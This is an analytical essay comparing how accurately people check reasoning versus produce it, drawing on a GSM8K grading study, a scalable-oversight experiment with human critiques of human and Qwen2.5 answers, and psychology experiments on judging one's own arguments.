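The figures fit better if graders sometimes deferred to the answer shown. A grader who solved every problem, but accepted the answer shown in a fifth of the cases where hers differed, would reject about 80% of wrong answers and accept about 85% of right answers with sound reasoning. The observed figures were 80.3% and 83.1%. But she would also have to read the steps to catch the VAIR solutions, so grading should take at least as long as solving, and it actually took less time.

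Most likely, many graders followed the written steps and looked for errors without solving the whole problem themselves. A grader who does this can notice that a solution uses a number before calculating it, but may accept 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000 because subtracting those numbers is the right step. Some participants may have solved every problem again while others skimmed, but the average scores don't show who did which.

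This method of grading was much less accurate than solve-and-compare. On a set with equal numbers of sound solutions and wrong answers, the participants' accuracy would be 81.7%, compared with 90.4% for solve-and-compare. Correcting the 81.7% for guessing lowers it to 63.4%, more than 17 points below the solving score. The raw scores for grading and solving look equal partly because a yes-or-no judgement is much easier to get right by luck.

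### Whether a missing step is a flaw

People detected missing steps at a rate near chance. This kind of flaw could account for the whole VAIR deficit. If people caught 50% of the missing steps and the four kinds of flaw were equally common, they must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds to reach 74.5% overall. That 83% is slightly above their accuracy at solving.

Even so, the missing steps evidently affected some graders' marks. The graders marked down about half of the solutions with missing steps, compared with 16.9% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0.

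Others may have noticed an omission and decided that it didn't matter. In the cycling problem, a reader who sees 40 miles become 25 can do the missing subtraction of 15 in her head. Many teachers would give that solution full marks, and experienced mathematicians often leave out larger steps. But by the study's standard, a grader who filled in the step herself and awarded a 3 made an error.

The instructions left room for this disagreement. The rubric lists "logical leaps" among the faults that deserve a mark of 1, but none of the six worked examples loses marks for leaving out a step. One skips its final subtraction, but the explanation for its mark of 0 mentions only that it relies on facts missing from the problem. Another gets a 1 because its steps are shuffled, so participants knew that Sun and colleagues objected to a strange order. Without that example, some would probably have given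 shuffled solutions full marks too, since every calculation in them is correct.

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty when building tests for models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious test items by hand and found that when test builders plant errors, an answer can be labeled worse because it was altered, even when it is actually better. A solution to an easy problem with a step removed may be mislabeled in a similar way. Sun and colleagues know that they removed something, but whether the remaining solution is invalid depends on how much a solution should spell out.

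Solvers may not have had to meet the standard that graders were supposed to apply. Models doing the solving task were told to give a final answer in a fixed format. If a right final answer was also enough for people, those who skipped a step while solving got full credit for work they were supposed to mark down when grading. In that case, holding solvers to the grading rubric would have lowered the 80.8% and reduced the deficit, perhaps to nothing.

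The planted flaws also differ from many of those in real schoolwork. A student can reach the right number through a misconception that happens to work for that question. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied such responses from students on the mathematics platform Eedi. Of the cases where a model overlooked the misconception, 71% came from two types of question, both of which let flawed reasoning produce the correct number. A VAIR solution with shuffled steps or a missing one contains no misconception, only a damaged explanation of a correct method. People who are good at noticing that damage might be poor at recognising a wrong method that gives the right answer, or the other way round.

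### How much time grading saved

Solving took longest, so the time ratio was above 1 for every kind of solution. Grading took less time for sound solutions than for either kind of flawed solution. All the differences were statistically significant, but with 585 responses per task, even a modest difference could be significant. The ratio also reflects more than thinking time.

Solvers had to write out their steps, while graders only had to choose a mark. In the class problem, a solver had to enter four short calculations, which could take longer than doing them. A grader who did the same arithmetic mentally would finish sooner, even without a quicker way to check the answer.

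Participants also had more practice at grading, since each graded nine solutions but solved only three problems. Practice can make people much faster at short online tasks. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants looked at pairs of social media posts and chose which one a moderator should review first. They averaged 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. Mathematics solutions take more reading, so the drop may have been smaller for Sun and colleagues' participants. Having half of them solve first balances the order of the tasks, but they still had three times as many attempts at grading as at solving.

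People who read the steps should take longer on flawed solutions, as these graders did. A sound solution gives them no reason to stop, but when a step looks odd, they have to go back to the problem, decide whether the step is wrong, and choose a score of 0, 1 or 2. The time saved by checking therefore depends partly on how many of the solutions are sound. Two-thirds of the solutions in this experiment were flawed, so someone grading mostly sound solutions would probably have saved more time.

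These times exclude the work of producing the solutions. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), GSM8K's creators paid contractors to write the problems and other contractors to solve them. Counting that work wouldn't matter to a teacher whose students hand in their homework anyway, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to spend an hour of human effort on solving problems once or on solving them and having someone else check the results.

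### Slips on easy problems

A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in GSM8K, according to *SBI-RAG* (2024), a paper on software for teaching word problems. But the adults in the experiment got 19.2% of their answers wrong, even with calculators.

Some of those answers may have been right and the answer key wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that mistakes and ambiguities in the labels explained more than half of models' failures on most of the tests it examined. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* also found reasoning errors from GSM8K in later tests that reused its material. In this experiment, a faulty reference solution would lower both scores, because solvers would lose credit for a right answer and graders would lose credit for marking down a flawed solution that was labeled sound. But the leading models'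 answers agree with the key on nearly all the problems, so such errors must be rare, and most of the participants' mistakes must have been their own.

Because the problems were so easy, those mistakes were probably slips, such as misreading a sentence or forgetting the last step, more than gaps in knowledge. A person who reads "half of his total time" as "half a day" will get the problem wrong as a solver and may mark down a sound solution as a grader, which would help explain why the two scores were so close. If so, the experiment compares how carefully people solve and grade problems that they mostly know how to do. Since solving accuracy was already 80.8%, even perfect grading would have scored only 19.2 points higher. The gap could be far larger on problems that few people can solve.

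## Is judging other answers more accurate than answering alone?

Sun and colleagues' graders judged one solution at a time. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people two answers to the same multiple-choice question and asked them to pick the right option. They were right 76% of the time on average, compared with 64% for people who answered alone. But each of their answers relied on the work of three people, and most of the advantage disappears when both methods get the same amount of human work.

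### Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques

The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering subjects and 10 in the liberal arts. Most had worked full time as data annotators, who label and judge material for AI developers. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations:

- English reading, from a university test (CET-6) that few of the participants had passed
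- mathematics, from the easier part of the college entrance examination
- Chinese reading, from the same examination
- figure puzzles, from the civil service examination, which ask for the rule behind a series of shapes
- civil service questions on logic, language and quantities

In the first stage, a participant chose an option and wrote down the reasons for it. In the second, the critique stage, another participant read the question and two of these answers, commented on them and chose an option. Critics could side with either answer, accept both, or reject both and choose another option. In the third stage, someone read the question, two answers and two critiques of them, and chose an option. Participants could not consult outside references. The time limit was 20 minutes per question at each stage, but the deadlines applied to whole packages of questions, so people could spend longer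 on a hard one.

An example from the instructions shows how a written reason can help a critic. A question about a passage on traditional crafts asks which of four options does not illustrate their value. One answer picks farm tools. The other picks medical pottery, because the passage mentions pottery only for eating and daily living. A critic can confirm that by finding one phrase in the passage, which is much quicker than weighing all four options.

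Every stage ends in a choice among the same options, so a guess is equally likely to be right at each, and the raw scores can be compared without correcting for chance. But people who answer a multiple-choice question are already checking the options in front of them. The experiment therefore measures how much two other people's answers help someone answering the same question, rather than how checking compares with producing an answer from scratch.

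Wen and colleagues assigned people to stages at random, and everyone worked at several stages, so the critics were not a more able group. But a critique has to come after the answers it discusses, and the researchers held feedback sessions and improved the guidelines as they went, which would favor the later stages. They don't mention a rule against people critiquing answers to a question they had already answered.

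### More accurate, but hardly faster

Critics did better than people answering alone on all five sets:

| Question set | Answering alone (%) | Critique (%) | Gain (points) | Minutes to answer | Minutes to critique | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | +9.0 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 1.08 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | +16.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | +7.1 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 1.28 |
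| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | +10.0 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 1.05 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | +14.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 1.05 |
| Average | 64.3 | 75.7 | +11.4 | 16.8 | 15.4 | 1.09 |

Critiques took 8% less time overall, and more than half of the time saved was in Chinese reading. They saved no time in mathematics, unlike in Sun and colleagues' experiment, probably because these critics had to write out their reasons just as the answerers did. The critics also had to read two solutions instead of one.

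People also felt surer of their choices as critics. On a five-point scale, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.9.

To test whether critics were only repeating what they had read, Wen and colleagues compared them with what they call naive voting. This method takes the option given in both answers, or picks one of the two at random if they differ. It was right 63% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the critics.

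Beating naive voting is less demanding than it sounds, because voting gives two people no advantage over one. If they agree, either of them would have given the same answer, and if they disagree, a coin decides. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011), a theoretical paper on group decisions, also finds that voting between two people is equivalent to letting one of them, picked at random, decide. Critics who beat naive voting therefore did better than they would have by copying one of the answers, but not necessarily better than three people could have done by voting.

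Naive voting shows how often the answers critics saw were right. Several people answered each question, but critics read only two of their answers. In Chinese reading, those two answers were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 71.6% for all the answers. Critics there were about 14 points more accurate than the answers they read, which is twice the gain in the table.

### Counting the work behind the answers

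A critic's score depends on the two people who wrote the answers as well as on her own work. A fair test gives the other side the same number of people, which is what a matched-effort comparison does. The count goes as follows:

1. One answer costs one unit of work.
2. One critique costs about one unit as well. In minutes this is nearly right, since critiques took 15.4 and answers 16.8.
3. A critique needs two answers to discuss, so a single critique costs three units in total.
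4. Several critics can read the same two answers. Three critiques therefore cost five units, two for the answers and three for the critiques.
5. Five people answering alone also cost five units.

Each side then needs a way to turn several choices into one. Wen and colleagues used a majority vote, in which the most popular option wins and a random pick settles any tie. (Their general formula for the number of votes would divide five units by three and give one and two-thirds critiques. Their worked example counts the shared answers only once, as here.)

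| Question set | Three critiques, voted (%) | Five answers, voted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.8 | 55.8 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | 86.6 | 81.8 | +4.8 |
| Chinese reading | 84.4 | 79.7 | +4.7 |
| Figure puzzles | 77.1 | 78.1 | −1.0 |
| Civil service | 84.9 | 83.6 | +1.3 |
| Average | 78.7 | 75.8 | +2.9 |

At equal effort, the advantage of critiques falls from 11 points to about 3. A vote among three critiques is 14.4 points more accurate than one person's answer (78.7% versus 64.3%). A vote among five people who never see one another's work gains 11.5 points, or about four-fifths of that improvement. On the figure puzzles, the five separate answers did slightly better than the critiques.

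The remaining 3 points are also uncertain. If we treat the five sets as a small sample of possible sets, the 95% interval for the average advantage is about −0.4 to 6.3 points. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 7 to 16 points for the raw gain of 11.4 points. Critics therefore clearly beat individuals, but they may not beat a vote that uses the same resources.

Voting among five answers improved accuracy by 11.5 points over a single answer, but voting among three critiques improved it by only 3 points over a single critique. Having fewer voters explains part of the difference. The three critics had also read the same two answers, so a persuasive mistake in either answer could mislead most or all of them, and voting would not correct it.

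This makes five units a slightly unfavorable point for comparing the two methods. A single critique uses three units and was right 75.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as a vote among five answers. The natural comparison is with a vote among three answers, which the paper doesn't report, but we can estimate it roughly. If each person were right 64% of the time on every question, independently of the others, and mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a vote among three people would be right 76% of the time and a vote among five 86%. Three votes would then give 12 of the 22 points that five votes add. The actual gain from five votes was 11.5 points, so the same proportion would put a vote among three answers at about 71%, about 5 points below a single critique.

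The actual vote among five people was right only 76% of the time, rather than the 86% expected from independent voters, because some questions mislead many people at once. Anyone who assumed independence would conclude that pooling explains the critics' whole advantage, since three independent voters would match the critics' 76%.

Matching effort matters more to a manager deciding how to spend 80 minutes of staff time per question than to a company whose AI model writes answers at almost no cost. The company needs to know how much a critic can improve on the answers she reads.

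### Easier judgement or pooled information

Wen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the critics' success. Earlier answers give a critic a structure to build on. Reading two answers also lets a critic judge which is better instead of whether one is right, and Wen and colleagues cite research on educational assessment in which people are often better at such relative judgements. They also think that critics can attend less to details and more to general principles of good reasoning.

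Alternatively, critics may be no better at judging than at answering, but know more by the time they choose. A critic who works out her own answer and then reads two others has three answers to compare. If one of the others agrees with hers, she can be more confident. If both disagree with hers and agree with each other, she may be right to change her mind. Comparing the answers would improve her accuracy even if the written reasons were useless.

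Matched effort tests the alternative in its simplest form, where pooling means counting votes. Vote-counting doesn't explain the critics' extra 3 points (or 5, by the rough estimate for three units). But people can also pool information by exchanging reasons, which can work better than adding up opinions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), groups of five people discussed estimation questions and agreed on answers that were less biased than the average of the members' first estimates. The main experiment used 1,400 people, and a smaller one repeated it in a laboratory with 100. The groups were combining what each member knew rather than checking a finished answer, but a critic who reads two explanations can combine information in the same way.

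Comparing answers has its clearest advantage when most people make the same mistake. *When majority voting fails* (2012) asked 30 workers to translate each of five Chinese idioms, and the most popular translation never matched the reference. Two-thirds of the workers translated one idiom as "Three into a tiger", although it means that people come to believe a rumor they hear often enough. More votes would not fix such errors, but asking workers to compare translations and discard the weaker ones sometimes did, presumably because people who can't produce the right meaning can still recognise it. However, the reference was strict enough to exclude "Two birds with one stone", which most translators would accept for an idiom meaning to achieve two things at once.

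Critics could have made similar corrections in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but the reported averages don't show how often they did. The most informative cases would be those in which only one answer was right and those in which both were wrong. A critic who does well only in the first case is good at choosing between answers, while one who also does well in the second can find errors that both of the other people missed. Every critic saw both the chosen options and the reasons for them, so the averages also can't show how much each helped. A replication could show some critics only the two chosen options and others the full answers. A third group could read one answer instead of two, to test whether comparing answers matters.

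Another weakness of the pairwise explanation is that two people who are each right about 64% of the time will often choose the same option. The critic then has two explanations of one choice, with no rival answer to compare it to, and must still decide whether that choice is right.

### Do further rounds of criticism help?

The paper's main interest was the third stage, the critique of critiques. If judging a critique is easier than writing one, people might be able to supervise work that is too hard for them to judge directly, by judging critiques of it instead. A single critique of critiques uses five units (two answers, two critiques and itself), so it can be compared with the two votes above. It was right 80.3% of the time on average, 1.6 points above three voted critiques and 4.5 above five voted answers. Across the five sets, its advantage over the voted critiques ranged from zero in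 Chinese reading to 4 points in mathematics.

For English reading and mathematics, Wen and colleagues added a fourth stage, in which people judged two critiques of critiques. This brings the cost to seven units, and the matched comparisons are as follows:

| Seven units of work spent on | English reading (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven answers, voted | 57.0 | 85.9 |
| Five critiques, voted | 63.3 | 88.3 |
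| Three critiques of critiques, voted | 63.0 | 91.1 |
| One judgement at the fourth stage | 67.2 | 93.8 |

The later stages generally did better for the same amount of work, and in English reading the last stage beat seven separate answers by 10 points. This is the paper's best evidence that reading other people's reasoning helps beyond voting alone. However, the question sets are small, and the last stage beat the one before it by the equivalent of fewer than three questions in English reading and fewer than two in mathematics.

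People spent 13.8 minutes on average critiquing critiques, 3 minutes less than they spent answering, although they had far more to read. In Chinese reading they spent only 10.3 minutes, and their confidence was higher than at the earlier stages. These results fit the hypothesis that the task gets easier. They would also fit if people saw four earlier participants' choices, noticed that most of them agreed, and didn't study the passage very closely. People who did this would usually be right on these questions, because the earlier participants usually were.

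The naive vote is again too weak to rule this out. At this stage it counts the two answers and the two critiques equally, and it was right 74% of the time. Adopting one critique at random would do slightly better on average, since critiques were right about 76% of the time.

### Harder questions, with answers from a language model

In a second experiment, the same participants judged AI models' answers to questions that most of them found too hard. The mathematics questions were the last two multiple-choice questions of college entrance papers, which are the hardest, and the English reading questions came from TEM4, a test for students majoring in English. The answers came from two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Both are far weaker than current models, but they did better than the participants on these questions.

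Answering alone, people got 43.75% of the mathematics questions and 34.38% of the English questions right. When they critiqued the models' answers, they got between 53% and 69% right, an average improvement of 23 points. Most of that improvement came from the models, although it looks like a much larger benefit from checking than in the first experiment.

The improvement has two parts:

critic − alone = (answers shown − alone) + (critic − answers shown).

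The first part is borrowed accuracy, which a person would gain by copying one of the model's answers without reading it. The second is the critic's own contribution. Each set has 64 questions, so the parts are easiest to understand as numbers of questions. Half questions appear because the accuracy of the answers shown is an average over two answers.

| Questions and model | Right when alone | Answers shown | Right as critics | Borrowed | Critics' own contribution |
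|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 28 | 29.5 | 34 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 28 | 40.5 | 44 | +12.5 | +3.5 |
| English, 7B | 22 | 33.5 | 38 | +11.5 | +4.5 |
| English, 72B | 22 | 42 | 43 | +20 | +1 |

Over the four comparisons, people got 59 more questions right as critics than when answering alone, but they borrowed 45.5 of those (77%) from the answers they were judging. With the larger model's English answers, they borrowed 20 of the 21 extra correct answers. Each question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the critics' own contribution ranged from 1.6 to 7.0 points and averaged 5.3. It is encouraging that this contribution was positive in all four comparisons, but different luck on a handful of questions would have erased it in any one of them.

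The borrowed part of the gain doesn't measure people's ability to check. It would be just as large for someone who accepted everything the model wrote, and it will keep growing as models improve, even if people never catch another error. Borrowing can still be sensible, and a supervisor would be pleased to end up with 43 right answers instead of 22.

Even the critics' own contribution may come partly from answering rather than checking. Suppose someone answers each question alone, without seeing the model's reasoning, and uses her answer only to choose between the model's two answers when they differ. She picks the one that matches hers, or tosses a coin if neither does. Suppose also that exactly one of the model's two answers is right on 40% of the questions. In mathematics, her own answer is right 43.75% of the time and, if her mistakes are spread evenly, matches the model's wrong answer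 about 18.75% of the time. She tosses a coin in the remaining 37.5% of these cases and is right in half of them, so she chooses correctly 62.5% of the time overall. That is 12.5 points better than always tossing a coin, and it adds 5 points to her score over the whole set. The same method adds 2.5 points in English. The critics' actual contributions averaged 6.3 points in mathematics and 4.3 in English, so this method alone could account for most of the first and more than half of the second.

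In the first experiment, critics improved on the answers they saw by about 12 points, more than twice as much. The critics' own opinions were more useful there, because they could answer 64% of the questions themselves. They also read answers by two different people. Two answers from one model are more likely to share a mistake, and comparing them doesn't reveal a mistake they share.

The choice of questions probably helped the critics too. Wen and colleagues removed questions that a model always got right, where a critic can only make things worse, and questions it always got wrong, where a critic has to find the right answer unaided. This will have left a larger share of questions with one right answer and one wrong one, which gives critics more chances to choose well. Critics could contribute less on an ordinary mixture of questions.

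Models can also critique their own answers, which gives another baseline for human critics. The human critics were more accurate than the models' self-critiques in three of the four comparisons, by 1.6 to 7 points. In the fourth, which used the smaller model's English answers, the model's critiques were 2.3 points more accurate.

Further rounds had helped when people judged human answers, but they did little when people judged the models' outputs. People's average accuracy was 62.1% when they judged the models' answers, 64.5% when they judged the models' critiques and 64.1% at the next stage. People scored higher than the model outputs they were judging in all four comparisons at the first stage, but slightly lower in two of the eight at later stages, although Wen and colleagues write that people consistently scored higher.

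Critics of the models' English answers took about 17 minutes per question, compared with 22 for people answering alone. In mathematics, critics took about as long as people answering alone (23 minutes) when they checked the smaller model's answers, and 2 minutes longer when they checked the larger model's. They were also much more confident with the larger model's answers (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the smaller model's), although they corrected slightly fewer of its mistakes.

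## Do people judge an argument better when they think it is someone else's?

The critics in Wen and colleagues' study may have done well because they could draw on what two other people knew. An experiment can remove much of this advantage by having people judge their own earlier argument while believing that a stranger wrote it, because the argument then contains nothing they didn't already know. When psychologists tried this, more than half of the people who believed the argument was someone else's rejected it, although they had written it themselves a few minutes earlier.

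### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The experiment tests a theory that the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). In their view, the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. People usually think of reasoning as a tool for improving their own beliefs and decisions, which makes it puzzling that they do badly on simple logic problems and so easily find reasons for what they already think.

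If so, people don't need to be very careful about their own arguments. A speaker can start with a weak one and improve it if a listener objects. Listeners should be more careful, because accepting a bad argument may leave them with a false belief. In a later review, Mercier inferred that reasoning should work better when there is more disagreement, because people then evaluate more arguments and produce fewer. Sun and colleagues, whose graders marked mathematics solutions, relied on this theory for their claim that people are better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it.

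The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci argues in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020) that the evolutionary part of the theory depends on the undefended and false assumption that getting other people to share one's beliefs is an evolutionary advantage whatever those beliefs are. For example, a hunter who persuades the rest of the party to go the wrong way will go hungry with them. This objection weakens the explanation of why people would be lazy about their own arguments, but experiments can still test whether they are.

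### Giving people back their own arguments

The test uses choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly changes a person's earlier answer and sees whether they notice. In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people rated their agreement with moral statements, and the researchers then used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements. Participants often missed the change and defended the opposite of what they had said.

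In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues applied the method to logic. They recruited 237 people online and gave each five problems with an unstated premise. A problem of this type might say that a library owns some atlases and lends none of them, and ask what follows about its books. The answer is that some of its books are not for loan, and the unstated premise is that atlases are books. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote their reasons.

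Participants then saw the same problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their minds. On four of the problems the reminder was truthful. On the fifth, the researchers swapped the answers, so the participant's own answer and argument were presented as another participant's. Those who had been wrong saw the valid answer labeled as their own, and those who had been right saw the most common wrong answer labeled as their own.

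A second experiment, with 174 new participants, added an earlier stage in which people gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. The results for people who did not notice the swap were as follows:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
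| Right before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Right after the swap | 62% | 64% |

People rejected more of their bad arguments than of their good ones, so they weren't rejecting arguments at random. But they also rejected more than 40% of the good ones.

The second experiment added a stage to test whether people improve just by trying a problem again. After the quick answers, participants saw each problem again with their own answer, wrote an argument for it, and could change it. This didn't help, and on the problem that the researchers later swapped, people who would miss the swap fell from 53% right to 43%. They were about as likely to abandon a valid answer (24%) as an invalid one (20%). Their score rose only at the next stage, when the argument was presented as someone else's.

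This makes practice an unlikely explanation, but the last stage also differed in how many answers people saw. They saw only their own answer when they wrote their arguments, but after the swap they saw two, one of which was always valid. Some of those who had been wrong may have recognised the valid answer without finding any fault in the argument for the other one. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have shown some people the same two answers with truthful labels, or left out the arguments.

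### Loyalty to the wrong answer

People tend to stick with an answer they believe is theirs, even when nobody gives an argument for either side. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimates and let them revise their own. For one country, the researchers presented an arbitrary figure as the participant's estimate and the participant's real estimate as the other person's. Participants who missed the swap gave more weight to the arbitrary figure than to their real estimate.

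Some of the rejections in the logic experiments probably have the same cause. A participant who doesn't remember her answer, and can't decide between the two on the screen, may keep the one labeled as hers. She would reject her own argument however good it was, which could explain many of the rejected valid arguments. It doesn't explain why people rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, unless those who had answered correctly were more likely to recognise the valid answer when they saw it again.

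The rejections also don't prove that people had lower standards when they wrote the arguments. The task required a reason for every answer, so someone who had guessed still had to write one, and may have thought it was poor at the time.

### The people who noticed

About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second), and Trouche and colleagues excluded them from the main results. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice than those who had answered incorrectly (64% vs. 41% in the first experiment and 61% vs. 30% in the second), so the remaining group was worse than average at the problem. In the second experiment, 57% of all participants had answered correctly before the swap, compared with 43% of those who didn't notice it.

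The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggested that some of the remaining people were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. This seems likely, since the session took about ten minutes and paid 70 cents. The exclusion also tends to remove people who were sure of their answers, because they would be surprised to see a different answer attributed to them. Those who remained may have been unusually willing to reject their own arguments, so the 56% and 58% shouldn't be taken as estimates for people in general.

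However, many of those who said they had noticed probably hadn't. The researchers described the swap when they asked about it, and only 32% of the people who claimed to have noticed it in the first experiment, and 40% in the second, could pick out the problem it affected. Promising people payment whatever they answered made no clear difference to how many reported the swap, so fear of losing their pay doesn't seem to have kept them quiet.

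No other team appears to have repeated the swap with reasoning problems. The evidence comes from two experiments by the same researchers, although the second closely reproduced the results of the first.

### Stricter, but not clearly more accurate

Much of the 21-point rise in both experiments would have happened without any skill at judging arguments, so not all of it can be counted as an accuracy gap in favor of checking. Most answers in the first experiment were wrong to begin with, and everyone who rejected a wrong answer was left with the right one. If people had rejected 56% of their arguments regardless of quality, they would have ended up with 51% right, which accounts for 10 of the 21 points. In the second experiment, indiscriminate rejection accounts for 8 of the 21.

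Correcting for guessing removes the gap completely. At first, participants chose among five answers, so chance level was 20%. After the swap nearly everyone chose between two, so it was 50%. The formula for correcting guesses gives:

| | Right before the swap, corrected | Right after the swap, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 26% | (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 24% |
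| Second experiment | (0.43 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 29% | (0.64 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 28% |

If people who didn't know the right answer were drawn to tempting wrong ones, the correction for the first stage is too large. A smaller correction would make people look worse at checking answers than at producing them.

Participants were also only modestly able to tell their own good arguments from their bad ones. If we count rejecting an invalid argument as a detection and rejecting a valid one as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, compared with 1.6 or more for Sun and colleagues' graders. But this was a much harder test, because participants were looking for flaws in reasoning they had just produced.

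The design isolates how a change of label affects the way people treat the same argument. But it combines authorship with disagreement, because everyone who thought the argument was a stranger's also thought that they themselves had given a different answer. The researchers could have separated the two by also presenting people's arguments as those of a stranger who agreed with them.

Trouche and colleagues expect disagreement with an argument's conclusion to matter most. They cite earlier research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid ones from invalid ones. On this view, people judge their own arguments poorly mainly because they always agree with the conclusion. A reviewer who already believes the same wrong answer may then judge the argument little better than the person who made it.

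### Showing a correct argument to people who were wrong

Other experiments give clearer evidence that people can recognise an argument they couldn't produce. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 215 people a short logic problem online.

Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person.

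Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

The researchers set aside people with unusual answers or reasons, which left 19 who had solved the problem and 166 who had given the common wrong answer. Each then read a short argument written by another participant against their own answer. None of the 19 changed their minds. Of the 166, 65 (39%) switched to the right answer, and 62 of them could explain why it was right. The share of people who understood the problem therefore rose from 10% to 44%.

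The wording of the argument alone doesn't seem to have persuaded people. In a control experiment, the researchers changed the problem so that the same argument was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it. When the researchers picked arguments at random from those participants had written, 49% of the people who had been wrong switched. Confident people were no less likely to switch than unconfident ones. *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019) likewise found, in four experiments, that people's confidence in their own answers did not affect how they judged arguments of this kind.

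These results show that checking can succeed where producing fails, but most people who got the problem wrong read a correct argument of a sentence or two and still weren't convinced. If we count accepting a correct argument or rejecting a wrong one as a right verdict, the 185 participants were right 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The low score comes from the design, since 166 of the arguments were correct and went to people who had just committed to a different answer. Still, a supervisor who had made the same mistake would be in the same position.

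Missing steps made correct arguments less convincing. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave some people a complete argument for the right answer to the Linda problem and others an incomplete one, such as an assertion that Linda's marital status makes no difference. The complete arguments persuaded 50% of the people who had been wrong, and the incomplete ones persuaded 22%. Of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument, 18 wrote out a complete one when asked for their reasons, so they had filled in the missing steps themselves.

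### How correct answers spread in groups

Discussion is more effective than a single written argument. The best-known example is the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right cards are A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. According to Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 10% to 20% of people solve the standard version alone. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups.

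The researchers found a similar improvement with the Linda problem. Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. Voting could not have produced this improvement, because if each person has a 22% chance of being right and nearly everyone else gives the same wrong answer, a majority of five people will be right only about 7% of the time. Discussion can do much better because one person who is right can use arguments to persuade several who are wrong.

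In all 11 groups where somebody had already solved the problem, the whole group adopted the right answer. Only 3 of the other 11 groups found it. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising a solution that one member had produced. Only 31 of the 55 people who gave the right answer after discussion could solve two similar problems alone, so some had adopted the answer without fully understanding it.

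In Claidière and colleagues' experiment, the groups averaged 19 students. In half of the groups, students could discuss the problem with their neighbors, and in the other half they could only look at their neighbors' answers. The right answer spread quickly through discussion, in one case starting with 2 students out of 14, but seeing other people's answers brought no extra improvement. This suggests that hearing reasons helps more than seeing answers, at least for problems like these. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start, and the group never found it.

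Groups don't always adopt the right answer, even when a member has found it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier also gave three arithmetic problems to groups of 10-year-olds. On two of them, when a member had already found the right answer, the group adopted it in 14 of 15 cases. On the third, it did so in only 8 of 13, and the children's confidence seemed to matter more.

### Arguments that cannot be settled

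The problems in these experiments all have short solutions that anyone can follow, so a good argument can leave little room for dispute. Arguments about policy, or about which research is promising, are rarely like this. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann in which people rated arguments on topics such as abortion. Good arguments gave relevant evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or appealing to its popularity. People rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did.

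In one of the experiments, some arguments for opposite conclusions used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. Disagreement probably makes people look harder for flaws in arguments like these too, but without a proof to settle the matter, they can easily reject a good argument because they dislike its conclusion.

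## How much less time does reviewing professional work take than doing it?

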